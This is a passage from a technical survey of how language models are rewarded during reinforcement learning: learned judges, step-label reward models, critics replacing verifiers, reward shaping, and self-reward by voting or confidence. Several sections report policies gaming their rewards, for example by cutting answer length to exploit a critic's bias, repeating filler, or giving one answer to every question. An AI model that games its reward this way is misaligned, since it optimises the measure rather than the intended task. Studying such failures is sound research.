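On maths problems, the best values tested were $\tau_{\text{crit}} = 0.55$ and $\tau_{\text{pol}} = 0.6$. A judge that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average by guessing, so it earns more by declaring a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. If it declares a tie for every answer in a group, the policy earns 0.6 each time, so all the advantages are zero and the group doesn't update the policy. This avoids the noise that an ignorant judge would add by guessing.

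Cai and colleagues also used one language model as both policy and judge, and drew half of the judge's pairs from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without that store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones that the judge could no longer detect. This resembles the forgetting that McKinney and colleagues' experiments suggest, and keeping old examples is a direct remedy.

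With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 41.3% of the maths problems. This fell to 35.4% without the store of past answers, 35.9% without the judge's reasoning, and 36.9% when the judge assessed answers one at a time. Removing ties gave 38.6%, and using separate models gave 39.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the drops from removing ties and using separate models could be due to chance.

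The tests covered general maths, poetry and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver writes an expression that combines four numbers to make 24.

| Task and model size | Before training | Copying expert answers | Learned judge | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Maths, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Maths, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
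| Maths, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion (wins against the expert) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | None exists |

The learned judge nearly matched the automatic check on Countdown but trailed it by seven to ten points on maths. The expert answers in the maths tests were the dataset's final answers without any working, and the automatic check compared them directly with the policy's answers. The gap therefore estimates how much performance drops when a learned judge replaces an exact check. The method is meant for tasks like poetry, but in the poetry tests another language model, GPT-5, decided which poems won.

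The judge was also useful after training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each maths problem and the judge chose one by knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. The judge had evidently learned something about correctness, even though its training labels recorded only where each answer came from.

The method still had a cold-start problem. On Countdown, it needed more training steps than training with the automatic check to reach a similar level, because the judge had to learn to recognise expert answers before it could guide the policy. Cai and colleagues suggest pretraining the judge. On poetry, the rewards of both the judge and the policy fluctuated during training. The policy's scores on held-out prompts also fluctuated but rose overall.

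Authorship labels also limit how good a policy can become, because a poem better than the expert's earns no extra reward if the judge can tell that the expert didn't write it. Comparisons of quality don't impose this limit. Ibarz and colleagues' programs began by imitating people, then learned from comparisons and exceeded human scores on Pong and Enduro.

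## Evaluators trained on outcomes that can be checked

Comparisons and expert answers take human effort for every label. A verifier is a procedure that checks an outcome, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a match with a known answer, and it produces labels as fast as a computer can run it. But it can score only finished work, and only on tasks where a check exists. Its labels can still be used to train an evaluator that scores half-finished solutions or predicts the result of a slow and expensive check. It is less certain that such an evaluator can also score work that no check covers, such as an essay.

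### Step labels from repeated completion

Suppose a language model works through a maths problem in ten steps and gets the wrong answer. The verifier shows that the answer is wrong, but not which step went wrong. The simplest evaluator, an outcome reward model, learns from labels that mark every token as right or wrong according to the final result, as *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes. The correct steps before the mistake then get the same label as the mistake. A process reward model scores each step separately, so it needs a label for each step. People can supply these labels, but *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) notes that this is costly and takes skilled annotators.

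Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, gets step labels from the verifier instead. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) explains the procedure. A language model called the completer receives the problem and the first $t$ steps of a solution, and writes the rest several times over. The verifier checks each final answer. The label for step $t$ is the share of the $n$ completions that reach the correct answer $a^{*}$:

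$$y_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^{*}]$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer of completion $j$, and the term in the sum is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

If 6 of 8 completions succeed, the label is 0.75. This estimate is rough, because any true success probability between about 0.4 and 0.9 could plausibly have produced the same result. With $n$ completions and a true probability of $p$, the label's typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many completions.

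| True chance of success from this step | Typical error with 8 completions | Chance that all 8 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.4% |

Even with unlimited completions, the label would depend on which model writes them. From the same correct step, a weak model might solve the problem once in eight attempts and a strong one seven times, giving labels of 0.125 and 0.875. A strong model may also correct an error in an earlier step and reach the right answer, so the faulty step gets a high label. *SCAN* (2025) found that the noise in such labels comes mainly from models underestimating and overestimating steps in this way.

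The label measures the value of the partial solution under the completing policy, so *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* treats this kind of labelling as training a value model. The labels suit a critic for the completer, but they are less suitable for judging whether a step is correct or for guiding a policy much stronger than the completer. *DuaShepherd* (2025) therefore separates a step's correctness from its potential to lead to a right answer. It trains one reward model on human step labels and another on Math-Shepherd's labels, uses both to label new solutions, and trains a single model to predict the two scores.

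Most refinements of Math-Shepherd keep its label but use completions more efficiently. Labelling every step of a 32-step solution with 8 completions each takes 256 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* uses a binary search to find only the first error. The search completes the solution from the midpoint, picks the half that appears to contain the error, and repeats the process on that half. Five rounds, or 40 completions, are enough for 32 steps. But a mistake in any round sends the search into the wrong half, and the table shows how easily such mistakes can happen when the solution is hard to complete from a correct step.

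*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) varies the number of completions and trains directly on the share that succeed. Counting a step as correct whenever any completion succeeded would treat one success in eight the same as seven. *SCAN* concentrates on completing the most informative solutions and uses the confidence of the model that generates the completions to correct for that model's bias. With a generating model of only 1.5 billion parameters, it built a dataset of 101,000 examples. Other researchers have kept only the labels that match a much larger model's judgments.

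### Replacing the verifier during policy training

A critic trained with $\lambda = 1$ learns the same quantity from the final results of ordinary attempts. A single result is a noisier label than an average of eight, but it requires no extra completions. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a critic could become good enough to replace the verifier.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths with ordinary PPO for 800 steps, using about 560,000 attempts labelled by a verifier. The critic's explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55. They then froze this critic, went back to the policy from step 700, and trained that policy further, using the critic as both the only source of reward and the baseline. They call the method Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), although the critic and the starting policy were both trained with the verifier's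 rewards.

The critic scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 96% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, and when both answers were to the same problem, the figure fell to about 84%. After only 256 tokens, the critic predicted success well across problems but was close to chance at predicting which attempts at a given problem would succeed.

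It also gave longer answers lower scores even when they were equally correct. A policy trained on the raw score exploited this bias and shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. Li and colleagues therefore corrected the score for length and turned it into a yes-or-no reward:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's score at the last token, $b(\ell)$ is the correction for an answer of length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. They fitted $b$ and $\tau$ on 512 attempts with verifier labels, and the rule agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of those attempts. Because of the threshold, a policy gains nothing by pushing its score further above $\tau$. When the reward was the length-corrected score itself, without the threshold, the policy reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with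 a peak of 25.0% for PPO with the verifier. But the policy's accuracy later declined as it exploited the remaining length bias.

| Accuracy after 300 further steps | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | 22.7% | 21.0% | 71.4% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| PPO, every attempt verified | 25.2% | 21.7% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 41.8% |
| RFPO, half of attempts verified | 22.7% | 21.2% | 72.8% | 48.5% | 41.3% |
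| RFPO, no verifier | 25.4% | 21.7% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RFPO performs on par with supervised PPO. The comparison is not very demanding, because even PPO with the verifier improved the average by only 1.8 points, so a policy that learned nothing would have scored almost as well. The small improvement also means that the policy had little opportunity to move away from the answers the critic was trained on, and that movement is what usually makes a frozen reward model unreliable. The critic's ability to rank the policy's answers did not decline significantly over 310 steps.

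On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions used to test transfer beyond maths, the policy improved by 2.4 points without a verifier and by 1.7 with one. But the critic never graded science answers during training, so the test measures how well the policy's skills transfer, not the critic's.

A critic can also score an attempt before it ends, which is a more distinctive advantage. When Li and colleagues stopped every attempt at 4,096 tokens, about half had no answer yet. RFPO averaged 47.6% on two competitions during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit, and used 19% less GPU time. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens did better, at 48.3%, but took longer. These times exclude training the critic. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, RFPO failed. Fewer than 1% of attempts finished, only 21% of the attempts the critic rewarded would have led to a correct answer, and accuracy on the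 competitions fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

### Predicting which experiments will work

Some reliable checks take a lot of computation. For example, finding out whether a change to a machine learning program helps requires training the changed program and measuring its score. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a proposed change will improve the score, leave it the same or lower it, based on a short description of the program and the change.

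The training data came from about 28,000 changes that the researchers had run. They first trained the critics to imitate critiques written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large general-purpose model, using only critiques whose verdict matched the real result. For about a quarter of the examples, Gemini never reached the right verdict by itself, so the researchers gave it the result and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the critics with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

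On held-out examples, the 9-billion-parameter critic predicted the correct one of the three outcomes 60.7% of the time and the 35-billion-parameter critic 63.3%, compared with 46.6% for Gemini. However, the published scores of another model in the comparison imply that at least 58% of the examples were improvements, so the trained critics did only slightly better than a critic that always predicted an improvement, which would have scored about 58%. On the simpler question of whether a change would help, the trained critics reached 66.7% and 68.5%, a clearer margin over the same constant guess.

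Even a modest ability to rank ideas can be useful when each test takes a lot of resources. In one experiment, Gemini proposed 16 changes at a time and a critic chose which one to run. On 20 tasks not used to train the critics, the average score was 30.4 without a critic and 34.2 with either of two trained critics. Using the original 9-billion-parameter model as the critic, before it was trained for that role, gave 32.5, so training accounts for a little less than half of the improvement.

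Bai and colleagues also used their critics to reward a policy that proposes changes. The critic judged each proposal 16 times. If at least 13 of the verdicts agreed, the majority verdict set the reward, and otherwise the program ran the experiment. Only 36% of proposals needed a real run, so 10,000 runs were enough for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The 9-billion-parameter policy reached a final score of 25.2 with the critic and 19.6 without it. The larger policy reached 24.6 with the critic and 19.3 without it.

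On the held-out examples, this rule sent about 70% of the critic's mistakes to a real test. If the critic is wrong about a third of the time, roughly one proposal in ten still gets a wrong reward. The policy evidently gained more from the extra training steps than it lost from those errors.

In a further test, the researchers removed real runs from policy training. With the frozen 35-billion-parameter critic supplying every reward, the policy generally kept improving for up to 160 steps. They report this for only two selected tasks, so it is weak evidence that the critic could replace the experiments in general. They could also still measure the policy on those tasks afterwards, so this was an easier test than work that can't be checked at all.

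### Carrying judgement over to open-ended tasks

An evaluator trained on checkable tasks might learn general habits, such as comparing a claim with the evidence for it, that also help it judge other work. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea. Its method generates a group of answers to each maths problem, compares them with the known answer, and updates the policy with GRPO. It then reuses the answers, which would normally be discarded, to train the same model to judge whether an answer is correct, choose the better of two answers, and repair a wrong one.

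The labels for all of these exercises come from the known answers, so the judge's opinion never enters its own training targets. Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better judging gives the policy better rewards, but in their algorithm the policy's reward always comes from comparing its answer with the known one. Better judging can help the policy only because the two share a network.

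The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and a model of the same size that also reads images.

| Average score | Text: maths | Text: judging | Images: maths | Images: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on answers alone | 51.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on answers and judging | 53.2 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 56.6 | 57.3 | 58.8 | 54.1 |

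All the judging exercises in training were about maths, but the judging tests cover many subjects. On one of them, VL-RewardBench, the image model scored 62.7 with SPARK and 51.5 with GRPO on answers alone. The gap was only 3 points on the maths part of the test, so it must have averaged more than 11 points on the other parts. This is good evidence that learning to judge maths answers helped with other subjects. But Liu and colleagues did not use the judge to train a policy on those subjects, where optimisation pressure could expose errors that a fixed test would miss.

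They did use judging to revise answers after training. The model accepts an answer it judges correct and rewrites any other. This lowered the untrained image model's maths score from 49.1 to 39.9, because the model often misjudged its own answers. Revision raised the score of the model trained with GRPO on answers alone from 55.2 to 56.6. SPARK's score is 58.8 in both this comparison and the main one, so some of its lead in the main comparison may come from revising answers rather than from better first attempts.

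*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that rewards a policy for open-ended work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, first trained its large language model Kimi K2 to judge answers using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a general request, such as a piece of creative writing, then compares them in pairs using written criteria called rubrics. Some rubrics express the developers' general values, some are meant to prevent tricks for gaining reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The resulting ranking determines the policy's reward.

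Meanwhile, the model works on maths, coding and other tasks with automatic checks. The developers use the results of these checks to keep updating the critic on answers the current policy has just written. They argue that this grounds the critic's more subjective judgements and lets its standards keep up with the policy.

The argument is plausible for part of what the critic has to judge. Practice on checkable tasks could make it better at finding a false step or an unsupported claim in an essay. But a correct solution to an equation is not evidence about which of two poems is better, so the critic still relies on its preference data and the rubrics for matters of taste. The report credits the whole arrangement with improvements in areas including creative writing, but presents no experiment that isolates the effect of updating the critic. Researchers could test this by freezing the critic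 after its preference training, training a second policy with it, and having people compare the two policies' open-ended answers.

Another approach uses evidence from the domain itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Baichuan M2, a medical model that talks to a simulated patient while an evaluator generates criteria and scores the conversation. Medical records, real conversations and professional standards influence what the evaluator learns to reward. This approach does not rely on transfer from maths, but someone has to collect such material for each new field.

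### When success is too rare to teach

All these evaluators need examples of success. If a policy solves a problem with probability 0.001 and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6%. When all 16 attempts fail, GRPO learns nothing from the group. On average, the policy has to make a thousand attempts for one success. Problems that are too easy cause the same difficulty:

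| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 56% |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 56% |
| 0.999 | 1.6% |

A critic doesn't help either until it has some successes to learn from, and step labels also depend on successes. *ReARTeR* (2025), which trains models to reason with retrieved documents, reports that the labels for hard questions are often zero at every step, so they can't show where a solution went wrong. It discards questions on which all completions succeed and those on which all fail even when a stronger model writes them.

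The Kimi K2 developers likewise selected maths and logic problems of moderate difficulty, judging difficulty by how often an earlier version of the model solved them. Such filters save computation, but they don't help the policy with problems it can't solve.

Bai and colleagues ran into the problem while updating their critics during a search for better programs. As the program improved, successful changes became rarer. They suggest that GRPO then encouraged a critic to predict failure, which would be accurate but useless for choosing the next idea. Sometimes all 16 of a critic's verdicts earned the same reward, so it learned nothing from them. Across four tasks and two critic sizes, GRPO updates improved the final program in only four of eight cases. Another method improved it in all eight. It showed the measured scores to a copy of the critic and trained the critic to match the copy's word-by-word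 predictions, so the critic could learn from every result.

The most common remedy for rare success is to train on worked solutions first. Li and colleagues' base model solved 3.5% of the 2026 AIME problems, and 20.8% after learning to imitate 45,000 worked solutions. If every problem had the average success rate, the share of groups of 16 attempts with at least one success would have risen from 43% to 98%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so many would still produce no success, and the base model answered in a different format, which may have lowered its score. Across four tests, training on the worked solutions raised the average score from 16.4% to 35.5%, and 700 steps of PPO then raised it to 40.0%. Bai and colleagues' smaller critic also improved in two stages, from 41.3% to 55.6% by imitating critiques and then to 60.7% through GRPO.

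Where a solution is known, the policy can also start from partway through it. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If it starts after nine correct steps, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last step, raising its success rate there to, say, 0.9. It can then start after eight correct steps, where it succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, and the starting point keeps moving back one step at a time. By the time it starts from the beginning, it has practiced the other nine steps, so its chance of success is $0.5 \times 0.9^{9}$, or about 0.19.

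This resembles the way information about reward spreads backwards in TD learning, except that here the starting point moves. It requires a solution to start from or a simulator that can be set to any state. The policy also learns mainly about situations on the known route, so it may be unprepared if its own early steps lead elsewhere.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Programmers can also add rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. A carelessly chosen reward may change what the policy learns. Murphy gives the example of a football program that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

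In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of bonus is safe. The programmer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is 1 when the program is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, then without discounting the program gains 1 when it touches the ball and loses 1 when it lets go, so doing this fifty times earns no net reward.

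The proof adds up the bonuses over an attempt of $T$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first and last cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the policy did in between. The same holds from any later state $s$, so the shaped value of each action is

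$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. This is true even if the potential is a completely wrong estimate of how promising each state is.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses the condition on final states. If a dead end had a potential of 5, a policy trained without discounting would gain 5 by finishing there, which could outweigh a reward of 1 for succeeding. The paper also notes that the guarantee holds when the potential changes over time, so a program can keep improving it throughout training.

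The cancellation limits what shaping can do. Sixteen failed attempts from the same starting state still have identical totals, each equal to $-\Phi(s_0)$, so a method that compares totals learns nothing new from them. When a method uses complete returns, the potential acts only as a baseline. Shaping helps methods that learn from the next reward and the next estimate, because a step towards a promising state now brings an immediate reward. Murphy cites a proof that, when values are stored in a table, shaping is equivalent to initializing the value function to $\Phi$. In the corridor of 200 states, TD(0) took 200 walks to propagate the reward back to the start, but a good potential would give a new critic useful values on the first walk, before it had received any reward.

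### A program's own estimate as the potential

The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which the program is trying to learn. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the program's current estimate instead, setting $\Phi(s) = \eta V(s)$, where $\eta$ controls the strength of the bonus. The program then rewards itself for reaching states that it already rates highly, which seems likely to reinforce its mistakes.

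The cancellation is the main reason why it need not do so. If the critic overrates a state, the policy gains a bonus for entering it and loses the same amount (apart from discounting) on leaving, provided the estimate hasn't changed in between. But the estimate does change during training, so the learning process needs its own analysis. With the bonus, the TD error becomes

$$r + \gamma\eta V(s') - \eta V(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = (1+\eta)\Big[\frac{r}{1+\eta} + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\Big]$$

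The bracket on the right is an ordinary TD error with a smaller reward. So for TD(0), bootstrapped shaping has the same effect as dividing every reward by $1+\eta$ and multiplying the step size by $1+\eta$. With $\eta = 2$, a reward of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the program learns as if the reward were 1 and the step size 0.3. The outside reward still determines where the estimates settle, but all values end up at a third of their usual size, in the same order.

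The larger step can make learning unstable. For full updates that replace every value at once, Adamczyk and colleagues proved convergence for positive values of $\eta$ only if

$$\eta < \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 0.005, but the best single setting in their Atari experiments with DQN was about 2, roughly 400 times the limit. DQN moves its estimates only a little at a time, which may explain why it remained stable, but the proof doesn't cover those results.

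With shaping, the median score over 40 games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. When the researchers chose the best shaping strength for each game, 21 games improved by more than 10% and six got worse. Choosing the best of six strengths after seeing the scores makes some improvement likely by chance, even with five runs per setting. The equation for TD(0) also suggests that some of the benefit may come from faster learning. DQN's update differs from TD(0)'s, and the researchers show that shaping a related method adds a penalty on large differences between actions. Running ordinary DQN at several higher learning rates would help separate these effects.

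Shaping with the program's own estimates doesn't help it find a first success. If every reward so far has been 0, the estimates and the potential computed from them contain only what remains of the estimates' random starting values. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore needs worked solutions, easier starting points or a potential from another source before its own estimates are useful.

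## Systems that supply their own reward

Many tasks have neither a worked solution nor an automatic way to check answers. Some researchers therefore let a language model supply its own reward, based on a vote among its answers, its own judgments of them, or its confidence in them. Nothing outside the model corrects it during this stage of training.

A predictor that starts from random numbers can't improve this way, just as Byrnes's circuit learns nothing in defer-to-predictor mode while its output stays constant. A pretrained language model is in a better position because it has already learned from human-written text, including many correct solutions. If it judges better than chance, self-reward may help it apply what it knows more consistently. The information about what is correct then comes from the earlier training, and researchers disagree about how much further improvement that training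 can support.

### What a majority vote can add

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one with probability $p$ each time, independently. The probability that most of 11 votes are right is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{11-k}$$

Majority voting amplifies a model's existing tendency to be right or wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time produces a correct majority about 75% of the time, while one that is right 40% of the time does so only about 25% of the time.

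Voting helps less when mistakes cluster on the same questions. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. The majority vote is then almost always right on the first half but right only 8% of the time on the second, so voting lowers overall accuracy to 54%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the majority answer to a complex problem may reflect a systematic error of this kind.

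When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other. This can happen even when a model is right only 20% of the time, if its wrong answers are spread across many different answers.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on a vote among the model's own answers. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without using the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. An answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. The method then updates the model with GRPO on 32 of the answers and takes a new vote the next time the question comes up.

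They trained a separate copy of the model on each test and measured its accuracy on the same questions. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers for three of their models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 12.9% | 35.6% | 46.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after | 40.2% | 68.1% | 83.4% | 27.7% |
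| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 4.6% | 23.3% | 48.6% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 10.0% | 32.3% | 63.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 26.9% | 57.8% | 82.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 46.7% | 69.1% | 89.3% | 53.0% |

After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers on AMC were more than 20 points more accurate than its initial 16-answer vote, although a model that learned the first set of labels perfectly would only match that vote. This is possible because the labels change along with the policy, and what the model learns on one question can improve its votes on others. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored close to a copy trained on the test's true answers. These two results are the strongest evidence that a model can improve on its own reward.

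Most of the rise in the AIME score from 12.9% to 40.2% could come from the model learning to give the majority answer every time, since the first majority votes were already right on 37% of the problems.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the method's success on hard problems to a "lucky hit". Although only 37% of the first labels on AIME were correct, 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most did not match the wrong label and therefore correctly earned 0.

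But training can move in the wrong direction even when most rewards are correct. Suppose 64 answers include 11 copies of one wrong answer, 3 correct answers, and 50 other wrong answers that all differ. The vote gives the correct reward to those 50, or 78%. Yet GRPO makes the popular wrong answer more likely and the correct answer less likely. The useful learning must come mainly from problems where the vote is right, or from habits that carry over between problems.

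The method also helped less on problems where the model was weaker. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, but by only 17 on the hardest.

### Verdicts and confidence as rewards

Voting works only when a program can compare the answers, which rules out essays and most advice. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models for such open-ended requests. One model writes several answers, scores them itself, and pairs better answers with worse ones. It then trains on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the updated model writes and scores the next batch.

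DPO needs no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modelling, but replaces the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it. Training therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In a self-rewarding model, a taste for long answers would produce pairs that favour length, and no label would ever contradict it. Kimi K2's critic has some protection against this because it also keeps learning from tasks with automatic checks.

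Other methods skip the verdict and reward the model for being confident. If $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the $t$-th token of an $n$-token answer, two such rewards are

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t$$

The first reward is the probability of the whole answer, and the second is the average log-probability of its tokens. Two more rewards depend on the probabilities of all the tokens the model might have written next. One is higher when entropy is low, meaning that the probability is concentrated on few tokens. The other, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from uniform.

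*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared these four rewards and the majority vote on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 0.98 each have a joint probability of only 0.13, although each token is more probable.

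Averaging the log-probability over tokens avoids that problem but rewards repetition. The ten-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.105, and adding 90 tokens of predictable filler, each with probability 0.999, raises it to −0.011. Both the average and the low-entropy reward led the model to repeat itself. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model just became surer of the answer it already preferred.

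A further test used six training problems where the most confident attempt was usually wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. Confidence training had already corrected those two in the previous experiment, so choosing them favoured a positive result.

### Gains from random rewards

An improvement after self-reward doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

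| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The vote beat the coin toss by only 5.7 points. Someone who had tested the vote alone might have credited it with all 27.

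This model's existing habits probably explain the gain. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28%. Under the random reward, the share with code eventually rose to over 95%. Shao and colleagues got much of the same gain without any training by making each answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, which raised accuracy by 15 points.

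Other models gained much less from spurious rewards. Two OLMo models changed little, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Test-time reinforcement learning also often failed when Shao and colleagues tried it on models outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues had reported that it improved Llama and Mistral models on most tests, so differences in set-up may explain the conflicting results.

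Random rewards can push a policy in a consistent direction even though GRPO's advantages average zero when the rewards are random. In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with probability 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping can stop this token's probability from falling but never from rising. Under random rewards, likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely.

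Runs without clipping did not show the same steady rise over 650 steps, though some random seeds improved by chance and others got worse.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations. The first is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also explains the gains by memorisation. The second explanation is that strong models improve under almost any reward and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.

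The prompts matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction can evoke useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they all imply that anyone who claims self-improvement should show that a self-assigned reward beats a random one, on several model families and on problems newer than the model. On AIME 2025, which the models could not have seen, rewarding the true answers worked clearly better than any other reward Shao and colleagues tried, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that training should at least outperform a good prompt, which requires no training.

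### Rising reward and falling accuracy

The self-assigned reward can keep rising long after the answers have stopped improving. He and colleagues show why with the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$. If the most common answer has probability $p$ and the policy moves all the way to the optimum for the current vote, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

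With $\beta = 1$, an answer's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.76, 0.90 and 0.96 over four rounds. Real updates move it in the same direction, but only part of the way. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. He et al. prove that the most common answer's probability approaches 1 as long as it remains the most common and every update makes it likelier.

Sharpening of this kind would at worst preserve the first vote's mistakes, but long runs turn out worse because one network answers every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that a policy can get the highest possible reward by giving the same response to every question. In its extended runs, accuracy on new problems collapsed at about the time the reward suddenly jumped. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes how models trained on majority votes fill the answer box with one consistent wrong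 answer. Their scores on other tasks, such as coding, hardly change, whereas models trained on confidence get worse at those too.

He and colleagues measured when the collapse comes. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems with the vote as its reward. At first it did at least as well as it did when trained with true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers, and nearly every setting failed eventually. Training with the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

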